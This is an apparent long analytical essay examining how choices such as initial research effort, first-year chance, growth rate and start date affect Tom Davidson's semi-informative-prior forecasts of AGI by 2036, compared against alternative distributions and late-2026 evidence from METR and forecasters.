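The starting point affects the forecast even when the forecaster knows how often fields like AI succeed, if they convert that rate into a chance per doubling. Suppose they know that exactly a quarter of such fields succeed within a century, that all are equally difficult, and that each begins with ten researchers and grows at the typical 4.3% a year. If such a field goes through M doublings in its century, b must be M/0.288. Without taking past failures into account, counting from 1 researcher-year gives 13.9 doublings and a forecast of 4.9% for AI by 2036, while counting from 1,000 gives 4.1 doublings and 15.6%.

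### Four starting amounts

For the ordinary case, where the chance is uncertain, the formula agrees with Davidson's published result. His central inputs for researcher-years give b = 18.2, n = 9.6 and m = 2.4, so the formula gives 2.4/30.2, or about 8%. His table has 7.9%, which he rounds to 8%.

The table below varies the initial effort, R0, in the running example under three ways of setting b. The top row keeps b at 18.2. The middle row sets b to 1, which is Laplace's rule with doublings as trials, since the first doubling then has an even chance of success. The bottom row uses a different b for each R0, set so that a typical field has a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years.

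| How b is set | R0 = 1 | R0 = 10 | R0 = 96 | R0 = 1,000 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 18.2 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 1.4 |
| Fixed at 1 | 12% | 15% | 18% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 25% in a typical field's first century | 4.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 11.5% | 2.9 |

In all three rows, moving from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years removes about ten past doublings. This matters less when the other terms in the denominator, b + n + m, are larger. When b is 18.2, the denominator falls by about a quarter, from 36.8 to 26.9. When b is 1, n makes up most of the denominator, which halves from 19.6 to 9.7.

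Recalibrating b produces the largest proportional spread in the forecasts because R0 then changes b as well as n. As R0 rises from 1 to 1,000, b falls from 41.8 to 12.2 and n falls from 16.2 to 6.3. The denominator falls from 60.4 to 20.9, and the change in b accounts for three quarters of that decrease.

The Laplace row has the widest gap in percentage points, but it's hard to take seriously. With an R0 of 96, someone who held that view in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI by 2020 at 91%.

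The extreme columns are also doubtful, because the loose limits suggested earlier only allow an R0 between 25 and 176 researcher-years. Within those limits, the forecast runs from 7.5% to 8.2% if b stays at 18.2, and from just under 6% to just under 8% if the forecaster recalibrates it. The choice of R0 therefore matters much less to a forecaster who accepts these limits than to one who is willing to start from a single researcher-year.

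### The first chance and the growth rate

The initial chance makes a bigger difference. This table uses Davidson's conversion from a first-year chance to b and compares three starting amounts with a count that leaves out past failures.

| First-year chance | b | R0 = 1 | R0 = 96 | R0 = 1,000 | No past failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.0 | 11% | 16% | 21% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 6.0 | 9.8% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
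| 1/300 | 18.2 | 6.5% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 60.7 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The column for R0 = 96 matches Davidson's published figures for 11% growth. In that column, the forecast changes by a factor of four across his preferred range of first-year chances, from 1/1000 to 1/100. The starting amount has little effect on the forecast when the first-year chance is low. Someone who begins at 1/1000 already expects dozens of failed doublings, so ten more or fewer make little difference. The starting amount matters more when the first-year chance is high, because past failures then lower the forecast more.

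Davidson concludes that the long record of failed attempts to build AGI can rule out very high forecasts but can't by itself justify very low ones, though people often cite it to argue that AGI is unlikely soon. In the table's bottom row, ignoring every failure since 1956 raises the forecast only from 3.3% to 3.8%. A forecaster who arrives at 3% does so mainly because they believed from the outset that AGI would take centuries.

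Growth in the number of researchers matters about as much as the initial chance. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's forecast is 3.2% if the field grows at 3% a year, 6.0% at 7%, 9.7% at 16% and 11% at 21%. Faster growth adds past doublings as well as future ones, which limits the rise in the forecast. Under steady growth and the extrapolated stock, the 64 years to 2020 always contain four times as many doublings (n) as the 16 years after it (m), so n = 4m and the forecast is m/(b + 5m). This can't exceed one fifth, however fast the field grows and however optimistic the initial chance. Laplace's rule for calendar years also gave 20% for the same reason, since the target period is 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036.

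The growth rate of the typical field affects the forecast separately, through b. Doubling that rate to 8.6% lowers the central forecast from about 8% to 5.1%. This changes the forecast more than moving R0 from 96 to 1 does with b fixed.

### Later and earlier starts

In the next table, the start date changes but all earlier research stays in the total, and b is 18.2. Each column uses a different estimate of the stock in 1956.

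| Start (end of year) | Stock in 1956: 1 | Stock in 1956: 96 | Stock in 1956: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 6.5% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| 1966 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| 2000 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 2010 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Starting the count in 2000 raises the central forecast from 8% to 10%, the figure Davidson published. His high-end case, with a first-year chance of 1/100 and growth of 16% a year, rises from 15% to 25%. The high-end forecast changes more, again because of b, which is only 6.0 in that case. The 13.7 failures since 1956 therefore make up more than half of the denominator, and starting in 2000 removes more than nine of them.

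These figures depend on keeping earlier research in the stock. If the forecaster resets the stock in 2000 to that year's work, the central forecast is 9.5%. If the forecaster resets it to 1 researcher-year, the central forecast is 7.0%, which is lower than the forecast for a 1956 start with the extrapolated stock.

When each calendar year is a trial, the forecast depends only on the start date and the first-year chance, not on R0. Davidson gives the following forecasts for 2036.

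| Start date | First-year chance of 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

With a first-year chance of 1/1000, starting in 1945, 1956 or 2000 makes no visible difference to the forecast. With a start in 5000 BC, the first-year chance is irrelevant because more than 7,000 failures outweigh it. Davidson's giving ancient years less weight raises the central forecast for that start from 0.22% to about 3%. For the researcher-year count, adding the 21 to 33 extra doublings worked out earlier would lower the central forecast from 8.0% to between 3.8% and 4.7%.

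### Computing power and virtual successes

Davidson directly tested different starting amounts only in his count of computing power, which begins with what $1 would have bought in 1956. According to a footnote, starting from $10 instead would add about 1 percentage point to the forecast, and starting from $100 would add about 2.

The formula gives increases of roughly that size for his high estimate of 22%, where he assumes that a doubling of computing power is worth as much as a doubling of research. He more often assumes that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. In that case b is five times as large, and even the 100-dollar start adds no more than about half a percentage point.

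Lowering the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 cuts Davidson's high forecast for researcher-years from 15% to 9% and his central forecast from 8% to 6%, but the low forecast barely changes. If b is 18.2, the forecast is 4.4% for R0 = 1 and 7.0% for R0 = 1,000, so the second is 1.6 times the first instead of 1.4 times.

Davidson gives similar weight to half a virtual success and to a late start. They change the forecast in opposite directions, so he leaves his central estimate at 8%. But they don't cancel for a forecaster who accepts both. Applied together to the high-end case, they raise his estimate from 15% to about 17%, because half a virtual success can only give more weight to failures that the forecaster still counts, and a late start leaves fewer of them.

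### Averaging over several starting points

A forecaster who can't decide between the four starting amounts can take a weighted average of the forecasts they produce. Averaging the researcher-years instead would give the largest amount too much influence. The mean of 1, 10, 96 and 1,000 is 277, which would give a forecast of 8.4%, higher than three of the four forecasts.

Suppose the four had equal weight in 1956, with b at 18.2 for each. As with the start dates, the forecaster should then reweight each by its probability of no AGI by the end of 2020, which is b/(b + n).

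| R0 | Chance given to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 1956 | Weight after 2020 | Forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 25% | 21% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% | 23% | 7.2% |
| 96 | 65% | 25% | 26% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 25% | 30% | 8.9% |

The average forecast is 7.7% with the old weights and 7.8% with the new ones. The failures lower every individual forecast, but reweighting for them raises the average slightly because it shifts weight away from small starting amounts. Success was more likely to come early under those amounts, and they now give the lowest forecasts.

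The direction can reverse if the forecaster recalibrates b for each R0. A starting amount of 1 then has a b of 41.8 and implied a 72% chance of no AGI by 2020, while a starting amount of 1,000 has a b of 12.2 and implied a 66% chance. The absence of AGI by 2020 therefore slightly favours the small starting amounts, and the average falls from 6.9% to 6.8%.

Reweighting changes the forecast little, but Davidson, who once thought it optional, argues that it is needed to avoid a contradiction. In his example, Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that each press has an even chance of making one. If Alex keeps these weights whatever happens, every press gets a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But that chance can't be below 50%, because Alex gives 50% to the button never making a sound. Someone could therefore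 offer Alex a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If Alex reweights after each silent press, the chance of three is 56%, and the contradiction disappears.

The correction is larger when the views differ more. Suppose one forecaster sets b at 1 and another sets it at 18.2, both starting from 96 researcher-years. A plain average of their forecasts is 13.2%. But the first gave a 9% chance to the failures that occurred, and the second gave 65%. If they start with equal weights, reweighting should leave the first with 13% of the weight, which lowers the average to 9.3%. Davidson's results for calendar years show the same pattern. Equal starting weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 give 9.5% without reweighting and 5.4% with it.

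The average should also include the possibility that AGI can't be built. If that possibility has a weight of 20% in 1956, the failures since then raise the weight to 28% in Davidson's central case for researcher-years, and the forecast falls from 7.9% to 5.7%. With a starting amount of 1, the weight rises to 32% and the forecast is 4.4%. It seems odd for a belief about whether AGI is possible to depend on how finely someone divides the work of the late 1950s, which is another reason to distrust very small starting amounts.

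### The same forecast at the end of 2026

Six of the sixteen years in the running example are now over. Suppose that 2026 ends without AGI and that the number of researchers has kept growing at 11% a year. With a starting amount of 96, there are now 10.5 past doublings and 1.5 to come by the end of 2036:

1.5/(18.2 + 10.5 + 1.5) = 5.0%

The denominator is the same as in the 2020 forecast because nine tenths of a doubling has moved from the future to the past. With the other starting amounts, the forecast is 4.1% (R0 = 1), 4.5% (R0 = 10) or 5.6% (R0 = 1,000). In 2021, Davidson did a similar calculation for his overall average and found that continued failure up to 2025 would lower it from 8.0% to 4.6%.

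Most of the fall comes from the shorter time left, and very little from the evidence of the six years. For the sixteen years to the end of 2042, the forecast is 7.7%, compared with the 8.0% that the same method gave in 2020 for a sixteen-year period.

The 11% growth rate is open to doubt, because Davidson's sources ranged from 3% to 21% and the years since 2020 have been unusual. If growth were 3% a year after 2020, the forecast for 2036 would be 3.0%, and if it were 21%, the forecast would be 7.9%. These two forecasts are further apart than the forecasts for starting amounts of 1 and 1,000.

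AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which a headcount leaves out. Davidson's projections assume that this doesn't happen. If AI doubles the effective work of every researcher from 2027 onwards, 2.2 doublings remain instead of 1.5, and the forecast rises from 5.0% to 7.2%. If AI multiplies the work by ten, the forecast rises to 13%. These increases are small because the method counts only the amount of research. It doesn't account for the possibility that a machine able to do the work of nine researchers might already be close to AGI.

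### Direct evidence in late 2026

In 2021 Davidson thought the near-term probability should be lower than the count of doublings gives, because no AI system was close to running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. The evidence in late 2026 strongly favors a probability higher than the count gives.

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing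 eightfold each year, and the updated plot shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

AI does better at coding, where software can check the answers, than at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures like these suggest that AGI in Davidson's sense, which covers virtually any cognitive task, does not yet exist.

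A second measurement, of the pace of research, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

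In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment gave him a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, because AI is already much better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. In another interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all expect that in 2027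 AI researchers will be good enough for a company to prefer them to the best human team working without AI.

We can use odds to measure how strong the direct evidence would have to be to move someone from the doubling count's forecast to each of these views. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the formula with one virtual success, they are m/(b + n). The table uses the running example at the end of 2026, with R0 = 96 and b = 18.2.

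| Forecast | Stated chance | Doubling count | Required increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, full automation by 2040 | 50% | 6.8% | 14 times |
| Erdil, AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | 20% | 1.0% | 24 times |
| Kokotajlo, the same | over 50% | 1.0% | over 95 times |
| Christiano, superintelligence within a year | 33% | 0.5% | 95 times |

The comparison is rough because the forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so the table probably understates the gap between their views and the count. The forecasters also may not have started from a count like this one.

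Moving the starting amount, R0, from 1 to 1,000 changes the odds of AGI by 2040 by a factor of roughly 1.4 if b is fixed and roughly 3 if b is recalibrated. With b recalibrated, reaching Erdil's median takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 28 for the smallest starting amount and by 9 for the largest. That difference could matter to a forecaster who finds the direct evidence only moderately strong. One who rejects that evidence would still be far from even odds of AGI by 2040, since the largest starting amount gives a probability of only about 10%.

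The more one trusts the measurements, the less weight the count should keep. Davidson notes that a method like his is no use for predicting the release of the next iPhone once the company has announced the date. The evidence about AI is less conclusive than that, as the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts shows. But they disagree about the next few years of a technology they can observe, and whether the field began with 1 researcher-year or 1,000 has almost no bearing on which of them is right.

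## Forecasting methods that try to avoid a starting point

A forecaster who distrusts every figure for the initial effort, R0, can use one of several methods that do not require it. Each needs another number instead, and that number is often harder to choose than R0.

### Counting every researcher-year equally

One way to avoid R0 is to treat each researcher-year as an attempt, instead of each doubling. The forecast formula keeps its shape:

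chance of AGI by the target year = future work/(B + past work + future work)

All quantities are now in researcher-years, and B is the median amount of research that someone at the start date would expect AGI to need. In the running example, past work is 76,100 researcher-years and future work is 329,000. Laplace's rule sets B at 1, which gives an 81% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson used the same rule and got 71%, which is what growth of about 8% a year would produce.

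The early years hardly count. Adding 1,000 failed researcher-years from before 1956 lowers the forecast from 81.2% to 81.0%.

The difficulty becomes choosing B, since nobody should give the first researcher-year an even chance of success. Suppose the forecaster sets B so that a field has a 25% chance of success in its first century. A typical field that starts with ten people and grows at 4.3% a year does about 15,800 researcher-years of work in that time, so B is three times as much, or 47,300, and the forecast is 73%. If the field instead grows at AI's own rate of 11%, it does 3.3 million researcher-years of work, B is 9.8 million, and the forecast is 3.2%. When the forecaster counts doublings from 96 researcher-years, the same change in growth rate lowers the forecast only from 7.1% to 4.2%.

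The forecast is so sensitive because this method assumes that the forecaster roughly knows how much research AGI needs. The chance that AGI needs at most x researcher-years is x/(B + x), which is 10% when x is a ninth of B and 90% when x is nine times B. So the middle 80% of the probability lies within a factor of 81, and about half lies within one order of magnitude around B, which a field growing at 11% a year crosses in 22 years. In a doubling count with a b of 18.2, the middle 80% covers 49 orders of magnitude. That may be too wide, but Davidson preferred proportional trials mainly because the factor-of-81 range is so narrow.

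In a growing field, the method's forecast also doesn't keep falling as failures accumulate. At 11% growth, the chance of success in the next year settles at about 10% and stays there, even after 1,000 years without AGI. The method fits the economic model behind the doubling count only if φ is exactly 1, meaning that a researcher-year always improves technology by the same percentage. Davidson knows of no evidence for that.

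He also tried a compromise in which a trial is a 1% increase in the number of researchers at work within a calendar year. Returns then diminish within each year but not from one year to the next. He finds the results plausible but the reasoning less principled. The compromise still has a starting point of one researcher, because the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the headcount, and the logarithm of one is zero. Counting half-time posts instead of full-time ones adds a doubling to every year, or 64 in all by 2020.

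### Reasoning only from the effort so far

Another approach uses only the effort already spent. If z is the effort so far, a Pareto distribution gives

chance of AGI by the time total effort reaches x = 1 − (z/x)^α

where α, the shape parameter, sets how quickly the chance builds up. Cotton-Barratt explains the appeal of this distribution. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should treat all scales alike, and only a power law does this.

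With α at 1 and effort measured in calendar years, the forecast for 2036 is 1 − 64/80, or 20%, the same as Laplace's rule gives. This calculation uses no starting amount, but it still counts the 64 years from 1956. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gives 7% if the count starts in 1800 and 43% if it starts in 2000.

Measuring effort in researcher-years makes the start date nearly irrelevant, so the forecast depends mainly on α. With α at 1, every doubling of research has an even chance of producing AGI, and the forecast is 81% again. With α at 0.079, each doubling has a chance of about 5%, and the forecast is 12.4%. Someone who was certain of that chance per doubling would make the same forecast. The forecast no longer depends on R0 because α is fixed, so the forecaster never learns from failure.

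Cotton-Barratt sees no way to deduce the shape parameter and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. Such an estimate would need a starting stock of research for each of those problems. On LessWrong, where the essay appears as *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt gave no example and referred the reader to a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen.

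According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Mennen proposed in 2013 using the Pareto distribution to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off. This avoids an awkward feature of the distribution, which always allows some chance of success in the next minute, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near. Forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by more than a decade about when full automation will arrive, so people arguably don't yet have a clear idea of how much progress is needed.

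Davidson's main objection to the Pareto distribution concerns the early years. The distribution gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year after one year of failure as in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. With α at 1, both chances are 50%. This repeats the mistake of Laplace's rule, which ignores how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. If the first-year chance is instead set to 1/300, Davidson's central value, the two chances are 0.3% and 8.4%.

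The objection weakens as failures accumulate. After 3,000 years without AGI, his own rule gives a 48% chance of success in the next 3,000, because by then the record of failure matters far more than the initial guess. Setting b to zero in the forecast formula gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1. This is a good approximation when n is much larger than b, which isn't true in the running example, where n is 9.6 and b is 18.2.

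### Reasoning as a random researcher

A separate argument for setting α at 1 is in a style associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If a researcher working today is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of researcher-years from the beginning of the field to the arrival of AGI, they have an even chance of being in the second half. In that case, AGI arrives before cumulative research doubles. In a field growing at 11% a year, a doubling takes 6.6 years, so a researcher at the end of 2020 would put the median date for AGI in 2027.

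The forecast depends on what the forecaster samples. Someone who treats 2020 as a random year in the history of AI, instead of treating themselves as a random researcher, should put the median 64 years later, in 2084. This method replaces the choice of R0 with a choice of what to sample, which nothing about AI determines.

The predicted date also moves later as time passes. At the end of 2026 the same argument gives 2033, and at the end of 1957 it would have given an even chance of AGI before the end of 1958. Even so, if a field grows until it succeeds, most people who reason this way will be right, because most of the work takes place near the end. But the argument would work just as well for any other event that ended the field, such as a loss of funding. A forecaster also knows much more than their place in the sequence, including how the field has grown and what it has achieved.

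Growth could still be relevant because people join a field when it is going well. Davidson lists ignoring this as a drawback of all his research counts. A rapid increase in the number of researchers is some evidence that earlier work succeeded, but it does not show that the field is one doubling from its goal.

### Spreading belief between two bounds

A forecaster who can say how easy and how hard AGI might be can spread belief evenly over the doublings in between, as Cotton-Barratt recommends. This gives a log-uniform distribution. If the problem needs at least x and at most y units of effort, the chance of solving it by the time effort reaches z is

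ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Before work begins, the lower bound, x, acts as a baseline, and like R0 it cannot be zero. But once the field has passed x without success, the forecaster discards the part of the distribution below today's total and rescales the rest, so x cancels out. The forecast is then m/u, where m is the expected number of future doublings and u is the number of doublings between today's total and the upper bound.

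So the upper bound determines the forecast. In the running example, an upper bound of 10^9 researcher-years gives an 18% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, 10^12 gives 10%, and 10^15 gives 7%. Matching the 8% from the central doubling count requires a bound of about 10^14, the work of ten billion people for ten thousand years. It is hard to see what evidence could favour that figure over one a thousand times smaller.

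The lower bound matters again if the forecaster compares this model with others by how well each predicted the failures so far. With an upper bound of 10^12, the model gave a 71% chance of no AGI by 2020 when the lower bound was 96 researcher-years, and 59% when it was 1.

Unlike in a doubling count, each failed doubling here makes the next one more likely to succeed, because it removes one of the easier possibilities and leaves fewer in total. With bounds of 96 and 10^12, the chance per doubling rises from 3.0% in 1956 to 4.2% in 2020 and approaches certainty near the upper bound. This makes sense only if the forecaster trusts that bound.

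Cotton-Barratt suggests using the model when no single order of magnitude should get more than a 30% chance, which requires bounds more than 3.3 orders of magnitude apart. The model works badly if the problem includes a large, predictable amount of work, because many of the possible totals then lie just above that amount. It also works badly if a slow but reliable method exists, because probability should then be concentrated at the amount of work that method requires.

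For computing power, such a slow method gives a natural upper bound. Davidson sets it at 10^41 operations, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. His lower bound is the threshold of 10^21 operations described earlier. He leaves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than the upper bound, so each of the 20 orders of magnitude between the bounds gets 4%. By his count, GPT-3 had already covered 2.7 of them without reaching AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. If the largest system in 2036 cost $100 million to train, computing power would grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude, giving a 15% chance of AGI. At $100 billion, it would grow by 6.3, giving a chance of 28% or 29%.

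These forecasts are higher than those from his other computing counts, but he thinks the log-uniform distribution is better for anyone confident in the upper bound. His own rule handles such bounds badly, as he shows with an example in which AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and the forecaster is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. The table treats each order of magnitude as a trial and uses one virtual success.

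| Distribution | By 10^21 | By 10^23 | By 10^30 | By 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's rule, 90% sure of the upper bound | 31% | 57% | 82% | 90% |
| Davidson's rule, 95% sure of the upper bound | 49% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Log-uniform, 90% sure of the upper bound | 4.5% | 14% | 45% | 90% |

His rule always leaves a long tail of very hard possibilities. Keeping that tail below 10% requires putting the median close to the lower bound, here at about 10^22 operations. Someone who becomes more confident that 10^40 is enough must therefore also become much more confident that 10^21 is enough, although the two beliefs are largely unrelated.

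He mentions a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over orders of magnitude, as another option for someone with an upper bound. He rejects an ordinary bell curve over years because its tail is so thin that, after 500 years of failure, the forecaster would grow more confident of success every year.

### When AGI needs several achievements

If AGI needs several separate achievements, failing to build it in the first few years is almost no evidence of how difficult it is, which seems to remove the problem with a small R0.

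Davidson calls his model of several independent achievements conjunctive, because AGI requires all of them, in any order. To keep the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the first-year chance for each has to rise with their number:

| Achievements needed | First-year chance for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 |
| 2 | 1/100 |
| 3 | 1/60 |
| 5 | 1/30 |
| 10 | 1/17 |

The yearly chance of AGI starts far below the simple model's, overtakes it after 25 to 50 years, and then slowly declines. From about the 35th year, the two differ by less than a factor of two. With a hundred achievements, his central calendar-year forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%.

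In his sequential model, where the steps must come in order, the early chances stay low for longer and the later ones rise further. After 50 years, its estimate is also within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

One of the two assumptions behind the agreement is the fixed chance of AGI in the first century. He justifies this by saying the technologies behind his first-year chance probably needed several achievements too, so the figure already allows for them. A forecaster who disagrees has to lower the century figure, which also lowers the forecast for 2036.

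The other assumption is that the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain. The models use only the fact that AGI has not arrived, so it remains possible that a single step is missing. If the forecaster knows that three independent achievements remain, and applies Laplace's rule to each from 1956, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. It rises only to 22% by 2120. Davidson leaves this calculation out of his forecast because it requires a judgment about the state of AI. The calculation also treats the achievements as fully independent, so even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000, that progress would not change the estimate for the last three. This is hard to accept if the same methods solved most of the 997.

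Early failures count for less in these models. In the running example with an R0 of 96, the chance of AGI during the first doubling is 4.3% in the simple model and 1.4% in the model with two achievements. But R0 still affects the forecast. The next table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 when each achievement follows the doubling count and a typical field has a 25% chance of completing all of them in its first century.

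| Achievements needed | R0 = 1 | R0 = 10 | R0 = 96 | R0 = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 12% | 18% |

In each row, the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest, because b still has to change with R0. The forecaster still has to choose R0, and also has to choose the number of achievements.

### Which method suits which forecaster

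| What the forecaster can defend | Suitable method | What to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The rough amount of research AGI needs, to within an order of magnitude or two | Researcher-years as equal attempts | The median amount, B |
| Only that the field has gone on for much longer than anyone first expected | Pareto distribution | The shape parameter, α, and when effort began |
| A limit beyond which AGI would almost certainly exist | Log-uniform distribution | The upper bound, and the lower one if the field has not reached it |
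| How often similar fields succeed within a century | Doubling count | R0 |
| The same, and that AGI needs several separate achievements | Conjunctive or sequential model | R0 and the number of achievements |

The random-researcher argument is not in the table because it suits only someone who knows their place in the sequence of AI researchers and nothing else about AI.

The log-uniform distribution is a reasonable choice for computing power, because people can check and dispute the estimates behind both bounds. Researcher-years have no comparable upper bound, and few people would claim to know B to within a factor of 100. A forecaster who wants to use the research record therefore usually has to use one of the last two rows, along with R0.
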